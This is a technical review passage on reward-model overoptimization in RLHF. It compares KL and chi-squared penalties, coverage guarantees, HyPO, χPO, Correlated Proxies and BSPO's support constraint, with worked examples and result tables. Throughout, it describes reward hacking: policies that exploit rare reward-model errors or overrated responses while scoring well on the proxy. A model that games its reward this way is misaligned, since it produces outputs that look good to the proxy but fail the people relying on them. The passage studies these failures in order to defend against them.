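$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly when the ratio is large.

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are laid out as tables. Training makes the policy give only these answers, without changing their relative probabilities. Each of them is now 100 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the chi-squared divergence is 99.

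Suppose annotators had compared 50 pairs of answers to this prompt, all sampled from the reference policy. The chance that none of the 100 answers was a table is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With a single pair, it would be 98%. The table below repeats the calculation for rarer and more common types of answer.

| Type's share under the reference policy | KL of moving to 100% | Chi-squared of moving to 100% | Chance that 50 pairs contain none |
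|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 9,999 | 99% |

Each time the type becomes ten times rarer, annotators see a tenth as many examples on average. Chi-squared divergence rises about tenfold, in proportion to the drop in examples, while KL divergence rises by only 2.3 nats.

The same difference appears in the reward lead a type of answer needs before the policy switches to it. Under a KL penalty, a type with a reference share of 1% needs a lead of $9.2\beta$ over everything else to make up 99% of the policy's answers, and a type with a share of 0.01% needs $13.8\beta$. Under a chi-squared penalty, the leads are about $198\beta$ and $19{,}800\beta$. Making a type a hundred times rarer therefore multiplies the required lead by 1.5 under KL and by 100 under chi-squared.

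A policy can also exploit a reward model while keeping KL divergence low if the reward model makes rare, very large errors. Suppose one in a billion of the reference policy's responses has a mistaken score of a million. A policy that writes such responses 0.1% of the time gains about 1,000 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.013 nats, while its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence near zero without being any better than the reference policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the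 KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores highly. Writing the best one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL penalty seems to work well against such gibberish, because the reference policy gives it almost no probability. But the independence assumption probably fails in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and these results don't cover fluent answers that the reward model overrates.

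### Early experiments with KL penalties

Experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022 had already given reason to doubt that the KL penalty protects against overoptimization. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy reward model of the same size, varying the strength of the penalty. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping earlier would. A stronger penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

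All their labelled pairs were samples from the policy, so the result isn't due to labels collected from a different distribution. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. Early stopping is also valuable in itself, but a developer without a gold model has to guess when to stop, just as they have to guess $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Within one method, though, it predicts quality fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates instead of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence.

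### When closeness to the reference policy is enough

A reward model can be accurate on average over its training distribution and badly wrong on a small part of it. How much this matters depends on how often the policy visits that part. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\mathrm{train}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

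Here $D_\pi$ is the distribution of prompts and the policy's responses to them, and $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the distribution that the labelled data came from. The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

In the example with tables, chi-squared is 99, so the first factor is 10. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores every table 1 when the correct score is 0, but scores all other answers correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is 0.1, which looks small. Once the policy writes only tables, the average error is 1, the most the bound allows.

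The divergence in this bound is from the labelled data's distribution, whereas the penalty in RLHF is towards the reference policy. If $\mu$ is the distribution of labelled responses, then

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

A penalty towards the reference policy limits only the first factor. The second depends on how developers collected the labels, and changing $\beta$ doesn't affect it. Suppose tables make up 1% of the SFT model's answers but only 0.01% of the labelled ones. A policy that writes tables 10% of the time then uses them 10 times as often as the SFT model, but 1,000 times as often as they appear in the labelled data. If tables instead make up 30% of the labelled answers, the reward model has been trained on plenty of them, and a strict penalty blocks a change that the reward model could have scored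 reliably.

Much of the theory removes the second factor by assumption. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep it and measure coverage against a data policy that can differ from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues allow the labelled responses to come from a mixture of policies, but use the same symbol for this mixture and for the target of the KL penalty.

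Tang and colleagues treat a mismatch in prompts separately. If half of the prompts in reinforcement learning are about programming but only 2% of the labelled prompts are, the error can grow by a factor of about 3.6 even if the policy never changes. A KL penalty can't help with this, because it compares two policies on the same prompts.

### Local and global coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how much the labelled data must cover for RLHF and for DPO to succeed. They assume that the labelled pairs are samples from the reference policy, and define two conditions:

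- Global coverage: no policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does.
- Local coverage: the same limit holds, but only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Local coverage, where the data cover only the neighbourhood of the reference policy that the KL penalty permits, is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores are bounded between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. The trained policy's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most $2R$, so its KL divergence from the reference policy can be at most $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues then show that the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy by an amount at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean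 squared error on the reference policy's outputs.

DPO needs global coverage because it never samples from the policy. As in the earlier three-response example, it can put weight on a response that nobody judged and that the reference policy may never write. Song and colleagues show that the penalized objective can then be minus infinity. The infinity comes from the KL term, so the response might still be good, but nobody has checked.

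*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness differently. Part of DPO's loss acts like a KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy. This holds at the start of training, when the current policy and the reference policy are the same, and becomes less accurate as they diverge.

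Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. The results below are for TL;DR, with three runs per setting.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

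HyPO also improved on DPO when used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, with a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before training with either method. HyPO's win rates on TL;DR were below published results for PPO.

Since the fresh samples are unlabelled, the gains must come from better regularization rather than from new information about human preferences. The experiments don't test the coverage theorem, which would require varying the labelled data. They also don't meet its assumptions, because both datasets contain responses from many sources.

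The KL figures also show that the theorem's guarantee is vacuous in practice. The smallest KL divergence in the table is 27.1 nats. A policy with that divergence must make at least one response at least $e^{27.1}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, or more than 500 billion times, and $C$ must be at least that large.

Training works anyway, presumably because reward models generalize between similar responses, whereas the theorem treats every wording as a separate response. Covering the types of response probably matters much more than covering exact strings.

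### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues argue that KL is the wrong shape of penalty for this problem, and replace it with a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), differs from DPO mainly in one function. Where DPO's implied reward is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, up to a constant for each prompt, χPO's is

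$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The method also clips the difference between the two implied rewards in a pair. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can make some probabilities exactly zero, where DPO's way of rewriting the reward fails.

For large ratios the first term dominates, so the ratio grows in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R/\beta = 10$, the two limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

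The example that Huang and colleagues use against RPO shows the effect. It has a safe response with a reference probability of one half and two rare responses, one good and one bad, each with a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. If the reward model then confuses the two, and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{1000}$, the KL-penalized policy gives the bad response 99.99% of its probability. The policy with the mixed penalty gives the bad response about 0.8% and the safe response 99%. But if the reward model is right by chance, the mixed penalty also limits the good response to about 0.8%.

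Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a target policy grows with $1 + \chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the target's divergence from the reference policy. In the example with tables, competing with a policy that writes only tables takes about 100 times as many comparisons as competing with the reference policy itself. χPO's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the data cover other policies, whereas DPO's depends on the worst-covered policy it might choose. The theorem requires labelled pairs sampled from the reference policy, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, a model family that contains the best penalized policy, and bounded implied rewards. Like RPO's bound, χPO's contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that a developer can't observe.

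Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion for a broader family of penalties. With KL, more data are needed when the data cover the best policy poorly, but this dependence disappears with penalties that curve strongly enough, such as chi-squared. However, they count the penalty as part of the objective, so a policy can succeed by this standard simply because the penalty rules out everything better. They also assume the data come from the reference policy.

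Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, again with three runs per setting.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much more forgiving of a small $\beta$ or long training. At each method's best setting, which is also the usual one for DPO, the difference is 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. A developer who can tune DPO carefully may therefore gain little. One who can't measure true quality, and so can't tell when DPO has started to collapse, has more reason to prefer χPO. As with HyPO, the labelled summaries came from a mixture of sources, so the theorem doesn't explain the result.

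### Correlated Proxies: reliability measured on the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a chi-squared penalty by a different argument, one that doesn't depend on where the reward model's training data came from. They call a proxy reliable to the extent that it correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, which in RLHF is the SFT model. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This is a stricter standard than overoptimization, since a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the SFT model's doesn't count.

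Let $\rho$ be the correlation, $J$ and $\hat J$ a policy's average true and proxy reward, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards on the base policy's outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

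If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the true reward. The right-hand side is positive when the proxy's gain exceeds a penalty that grows with the square root of chi-squared and shrinks as the correlation increases.

A high correlation doesn't rule out serious errors on rare responses. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward on 99% of the base policy's outputs, where both have mean 0 and variance 1. On the remaining 1%, the proxy is always 2 and the true reward is always −2. The correlation is still 0.92. Relative to the base policy, a policy that produces only the rare responses gains 1.95 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses 1.95 standard deviations of true reward. Its chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 99, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement in true reward. It only limits the loss to 2.03 standard deviations, which is close to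 the actual loss of 1.95.

Under this definition, a reward model trained on pairs from other models can still correlate well with human judgement on the SFT model's outputs, and if it does, the theorem applies. If it generalizes badly to them, $\rho$ is low and the required penalty is large. Either way, the developer has to measure $\rho$ with new human judgements of SFT outputs, or a trusted substitute. Measuring it across prompts is also technically difficult, because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point, and changing it changes the correlation but none of the predicted choices.

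Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in RLHF, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The figures are medians over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 16.37 ± 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

The experiment strongly supports using some penalty toward the reference policy. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker, because the difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation across KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that stopping the unpenalized run early might also have avoided much of the damage.

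### What a KL penalty does besides protecting the reward

A KL penalty has other uses that a distance to the labelled data would not replace, the most important being to keep responses fluent. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) credits KL constraints with preventing extreme departures from basic coherence. The penalty adds up a log ratio for every token, so a few garbled words increase the penalty substantially even in a long answer. If a policy becomes nearly certain to write five tokens that each had a one-in-a-million chance under the SFT model, their log ratios add up to about 69 nats, which lowers the reward by about 3.5 points when $\beta = 0.05$. An embedding-based distance produces one number for the whole response, and an encoder trained on comparisons between fluent answers may have learned little about garbled ones.

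The SFT model's probabilities also reflect far more text than any preference dataset contains. They can therefore be used to detect unusual language on subjects that annotators never saw, though they don't measure whether the reward model is accurate there.

The KL penalty also helps preserve diversity. Without a penalty, a policy that always writes one top-scoring answer is as good as one that varies among several with the same score. The KL optimum keeps equally scored answers in the proportions they had under the reference policy. A penalty on distance from the labelled data would not do this if it only measured each response separately, because a policy could keep repeating one answer close to that data without increasing its penalty.

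The penalty can also stabilise training by discouraging sudden large changes in the policy. But developers estimate it from sampled responses, and a few with extreme log ratios can add noise. Tang and colleagues analyse the common practice of clipping these ratios, which reduces the noise but introduces an error that more samples don't remove.

All these benefits depend on a good reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a weak one limits how good the trained policy can become, while a smaller $\beta$ gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model. Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by changing the reference policy during training, or by using one term to preserve fluency and diversity and another to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. With separate terms, the KL penalty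 can be weaker because it only has to preserve fluency and diversity. AdvPO uses separate terms, adding an uncertainty estimate from the labelled pairs to a KL penalty. BSPO's experiments directly compare a constraint based on the labelled data with a KL penalty.

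## BSPO: staying within the support of the labelled data

BSPO (behaviour-supported policy optimization) trains the policy to avoid any token that would have been very unlikely at that point in the labelled responses. Within that limit, the policy may move any distance from the SFT model to increase its reward. The constraint therefore depends on the data the reward model was trained on, whereas a KL penalty depends on where the policy started. BSPO did clearly better than a KL penalty in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Its weak point is that it relies on a fitted language model to identify unlikely tokens and judges them one at a time.

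### Matching a distribution or staying within its support

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards and can't try new actions. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the record. The agent learns to predict the total future reward after each action, but these predictions are unreliable for actions missing from the record. If it picks the action with the highest prediction, it will often pick one whose value it has badly overestimated. The error also spreads, because the predicted value of each action depends on the predicted values of the actions that follow it.

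One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that this is too restrictive. If the behaviour policy acted almost at random, a policy that stays close to it will too, even when the record contains enough information to find a much better one. They restrict which actions the policy may take, but not how often it takes them:

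$$\pi(a \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \beta(a \mid s) < \epsilon.$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the behaviour policy's probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

Suppose a behaviour policy chooses equally among 100 actions, one of which is the best. Always taking that action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the behaviour policy, but it is within the support at any threshold below 1%. Conversely, a KL penalty hardly discourages a policy from taking an extremely rare action one time in a thousand, as in the earlier example of one-in-a-billion responses, while a support constraint forbids it. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Dai and colleagues cite as an inspiration, and *LASER* (2026) both argue that divergence penalties may fail to prevent unfamiliar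 actions or may limit improvement, depending on the distance used.

*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) points out that a support constraint also has the advantage of letting the policy deviate more in states where behaviour varies widely than in states where it hardly varies. Text varies in the same way, since many words can follow "My favourite" but few can follow "Yours". A single KL coefficient applies the same penalty per nat of divergence at both points.

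Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off in choosing the threshold $\epsilon$ as a bound with two terms. The first grows as the permitted policies move further from the data, and the second grows as the constraint excludes better policies. Raising $\epsilon$ reduces the first term but increases the second.

### One model for reward and support

Dai and colleagues treat the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the preference dataset as the fixed record. The analogy is loose because the policy in RLHF can generate any response during training, and the result of appending a token is certain. Only the reward model's training data are fixed. The reward model also scores whole responses, so checking token by token is an indirect way to find responses it can't score reliably.

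The check needs $\beta$, the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues' reward model, ScoreLM, keeps the language model's next-token output layer alongside the usual layer that outputs a score. They train it to minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \beta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\big].$$

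The first term is the usual preference loss. The second is the loss for predicting each token $a_t$ of the labelled responses from the prompt and the earlier tokens, weighted by $\alpha = 0.01$. ScoreLM was about as accurate on test pairs as a standard reward model at all three sizes tested. It needs negligible extra memory and computation because one network produces both outputs.

### What the theorems guarantee

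Let $Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of the total future reward after writing token $a$ in state $s$. The standard Bellman operator updates this estimate for a policy $\pi$ by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the text with the new token appended, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. BSPO's version leaves this update alone for supported tokens and gives every other token the lowest possible value:

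$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{\beta}Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a) & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Q_{\min} = \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward for any single step.

Applying this operator shrinks the largest difference between two sets of estimates by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to the same values from any starting point. At convergence, unsupported tokens have the value $Q_{\min}$, and supported tokens have values between $Q_{\min}$ and their ordinary values. A policy that always picks the highest-valued token therefore picks only supported tokens, apart from ties. Dai and colleagues prove that alternating value updates with policy improvements keeps raising the expected reward until the policy is the best one within the support.

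The BSPO paper describes its operator as penalizing unsupported tokens "without affecting" supported ones. This is exactly true only once the policy has stopped writing unsupported tokens. Before that, a supported token loses value if the policy tends to follow it with an unsupported one. This seems reasonable, since such a token does lead the current policy outside the support of the labelled data.

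A more important limit is that the reward in these theorems is the reward model's score. They guarantee that the policy will find the supported responses that the reward model rates highest, including any that it overrates. The theorems also assume exact values and a policy that can switch directly to the best token, whereas PPO estimates values with a neural network and changes the policy in small steps.

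Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already introduced the operator for control tasks in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and proved nearly the same guarantees. Dai and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to reward models, using a language model to determine the support.

### A short response, token by token

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so the condition $\beta(a \mid s) > 0$ would never exclude any token. In practice, BSPO counts a token as supported if its probability is above $10^{-4}$. It also uses the value of a state, $V(s)$, instead of the value of a token, which is equivalent because appending a given token to a state always leads to the same next state. A critic network learns to predict these values. Its training target is −15 if the latest token was unsupported and the usual target otherwise. The reward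 model's score for the response doesn't change.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy writes "Canberra", "!!!" and "Enjoy" before ending the response. The reward model scores the whole response 4. The critic has learned its targets and predicts a value of 3 before the response starts. For simplicity, there is no discounting or KL penalty.

| Token | Probability under $\beta$ | Value after the token | One-step gain |
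|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| !!! | 0.00003 | −15 | −18 |
| Enjoy | 0.02 | 4 | 19 |
| End of response | 0.3 | 0, with a reward of 4 | 0 |

The one-step gain is the reward plus the value after the token, minus the value before it. Only "!!!" is below the threshold, and its gain is −18. "Enjoy" has a large gain because the value before it was so low. The large gain doesn't favour "Enjoy" in particular, because other supported tokens in its place would have gained about as much.

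If PPO used only these gains, it would strongly discourage "!!!". But Dai and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, which adds later gains to each token's own, multiplied by $\lambda$ for each step of delay. This gives "!!!" an advantage of $-18 + 19\lambda$, which is 0.05 at the common choice of $\lambda = 0.95$. Without the penalty, the value after "!!!" would have been 4 and the advantage 1. The penalty therefore lowers the token's advantage by only about one point, and at $\lambda = 1$ it would have no effect on it.

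So the method's strength depends heavily on $\lambda$, which doesn't appear in the theorems. This may also explain why Dai and colleagues, with a lowest reward of −10, got similar training curves for floors of −10, −15, −20 and −25. At $\lambda = 0.95$, lowering the floor from −15 to −25 would change the advantage of "!!!" by only half a point.

### Are unsupported responses harder to judge?

BSPO is useful only if reward models make more mistakes on unsupported responses. To check whether they do, Dai and colleagues collected the responses generated during three ordinary PPO runs with different random seeds. They called a response unsupported if it contained at least one unsupported token. They paired each response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt, and measured how often the proxy reward model ranked the two the same way as a gold model.

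| PPO run | Accuracy on supported responses, % | Accuracy on unsupported responses, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91 | 58.10 |
| 2 | 71.56 | 62.25 |
| 3 | 74.81 | 59.01 |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on its test set. On unsupported responses, its accuracy was 14 points lower on average, though still better than guessing.

This is good evidence that the label is informative, but not that unsupported tokens cause the errors. Unsupported responses became more common during training, and later responses are harder to judge for another reason. Once a policy has trained against the proxy long enough, the proxy scores the policy's responses above the initial model's almost every time. The proxy's accuracy is then the share of prompts on which the gold model also scores the policy's response higher, and this share falls as overoptimization sets in. The figures pool responses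 from the whole run, so they mix the effects of support and training time. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same training step would separate these effects.

Length is another possible confounder. A longer response has more chances to include an unsupported token, and PPO's responses grew to nearly the maximum length allowed. If the proxy scores long responses too highly, it would look inaccurate on unsupported responses even if the unsupported tokens didn't cause the errors.

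### Comparison with a KL penalty

In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels. The policy started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model based on Llama. UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, so the responses used to train the reward model differ from those of the initial policy, as they often do in practice.

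They compared BSPO with five other methods:

- PPO without any penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward at a level chosen from earlier runs that overoptimized
- an ensemble of four reward models that subtracts their variance from their average
- the same ensemble using only the lowest of the four scores

With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and finished highest. Most of the other methods overoptimized. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, so the proxy score alone was a poor signal of when to stop training.

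The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as the other methods overoptimized, but stayed low under BSPO. This shows only that BSPO's penalty works as intended. The rising gold reward is better evidence that avoiding such tokens helps.

To compare BSPO with a KL penalty, Dai and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty coefficients and plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial policy. With the KL penalty, gold reward rose reliably only near the initial policy, while with BSPO it was still rising at divergences where the KL-penalized runs had already failed. They attribute this to the only partial overlap between the region close to the initial policy and the region where the reward model is accurate. A KL penalty strict enough to keep the policy inside the overlap also keeps it out of the rest of the region where the reward model is accurate.

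Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty hardly affected the gold score at a given divergence, but here changing the kind of constraint did affect it. KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing different methods, as they also found, but BSPO reached the highest gold reward as well as the larger divergence.

The published algorithm still includes a KL term, which developers can turn off by setting its coefficient to zero. Dai and colleagues keep it because the two methods are compatible. $\beta$ comes from a language model, so it already discourages garbled text, but there is still good reason to use both methods because a support constraint does nothing for diversity. In BSPO's theory, the best policy always picks a single token in any given context.

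With 15% of the labels deliberately corrupted and the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, every method's gold reward was lower, but BSPO's was still the highest. With a smaller dataset of 20,000 relabelled AlpacaFarm pairs, the proxy was less accurate, and both PPO and the lowest-score ensemble overoptimized sooner, while BSPO's gold reward kept rising.

In a further comparison, RPO won 29.7% of the time against BSPO and DPO won 26.3%, although both beat plain PPO. Dai and colleagues attribute BSPO's advantage to exploration, because DPO and RPO learn from existing responses while BSPO's policy generates new ones and has them scored. The comparison therefore tests the training method more than the choice of reference set.

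AdvPO mostly beat BSPO in Ono and colleagues' test, but the labelled pairs in that test all came from the SFT model, so BSPO had less to gain from using information about which responses the labels covered. Dai and colleagues didn't test AdvPO, so neither group compared the two methods on labelled pairs from other models.

### GPT-4o as the judge

Gold models are more consistent than people, so Dai and colleagues ran another experiment without one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original UltraFeedback preferences, which reached 82.94% accuracy on test pairs. They then trained policies with PPO, the lowest-score ensemble and BSPO, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses in place of human judges. The table shows Elo ratings, which summarize all the pairwise win rates, at two points in training. The initial model's rating was 1178.30.

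| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1181.77 | 1164.17 |
| Lowest-score ensemble | 1201.77 | 1195.39 |
| BSPO | 1224.92 | 1253.68 |

The proxy reward rose under all three methods, but only BSPO's rating rose between the two points. The final BSPO policy won 63.1% of comparisons against the final PPO policy, 61.5% against the initial model and 56.8% against the final ensemble policy.

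Most of the published win rates are whole or half multiples of 1/252, which suggests a test set of 252 prompts. If so, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. BSPO's lead over PPO is then very unlikely to be due to chance, and its lead over the ensemble is probably real. PPO's decline, which Dai and colleagues call severe, is much less certain, because the earlier PPO policy beat the later one only 52.6% of the time.

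This experiment had no KL-penalized run, so the evidence that BSPO beats a KL penalty comes only from gold models, and all of it is from the same research group.

### Problems with the threshold

Mao and colleagues considered having their method check whether the behaviour policy's probability for an action exceeds a cutoff, but decided against it. They argue that this check would need "an extremely precise density estimator", and such estimates are hardest to get right for the unfamiliar actions it is supposed to catch. Their method instead penalizes unfamiliar actions in a way that needs probabilities only for actions in the dataset.

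The objection is weaker for text than for robot control, where actions are continuous and Mao and colleagues modelled behaviour with a simple normal distribution. A pretrained language model predicts tokens far better than such a distribution predicts actions. But it can't learn much from the labelled data about probabilities near $10^{-4}$, because almost no partial response occurs often enough in 30,000 examples to show which tokens follow it once in ten thousand times. The model has to estimate these probabilities from similar contexts and from pretraining.

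It is unclear how much $\beta$ reflects the labelled data. The model could already predict tokens before it was trained on preference pairs, and the token-prediction loss has a weight of only 0.01. If $\beta$ stayed close to the pretrained model, BSPO would partly check for unusual language in general. None of Dai and colleagues' ablations tests this, though one run that replaced $\beta$ with the pretrained model's predictions would be enough.

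An ablation over five values addresses doubts about the threshold. Thresholds of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ all prevented overoptimization. At $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ the policy improved more slowly, probably because the higher threshold rejects too many good tokens and the lower one lets too many bad ones through. Since thresholds across a hundredfold range work, a developer doesn't need very precise probabilities.

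A fixed cutoff still treats different points in a text unequally. If a story needs a surname and $\beta$ spreads its probability evenly over 20,000 surnames, each gets 0.005% and none is supported. Where the next word is nearly certain, a wrong word with a probability of 0.02% counts as supported. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of definition and doesn't constrain the policy inside the boundary, so the position of the boundary matters a lot in these methods.

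Long responses make false alarms more likely. Suppose the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.5% at each step. A 200-token response drawn from $\beta$ itself then has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. BSPO penalizes individual tokens, so it can tolerate an occasional false alarm, but the accuracy test above labels the whole response unsupported if it contains even one such token.

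### Familiar tokens in an unfamiliar response

Dai and colleagues argue that a single unsupported token makes a response unreliable, because every later token builds on it. A response made entirely of supported tokens can still be unfamiliar, and they don't claim otherwise. A 200-token response in which every token had a probability of one in a thousand passes the check easily, but its overall probability is $10^{-600}$, compared with around $10^{-120}$ if the tokens had a typical probability of about 25%. Repetitive text can pass too, since a language model will usually predict a sentence again after it has appeared three times in a row.

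Methods that compare embeddings of whole responses, such as AdvPO and InfoRM, are more likely to detect this kind of drift. The accuracy test provides some evidence in BSPO's favour, because the proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on its own test pairs. But those responses came from policies that could also use unsupported tokens. Training with BSPO puts more pressure on a policy to find supported responses that the proxy overrates. Measuring the proxy's accuracy on BSPO's outputs would show whether this happens. The gold reward kept rising during the BSPO runs, so any such exploitation was too mild to cancel the gains.

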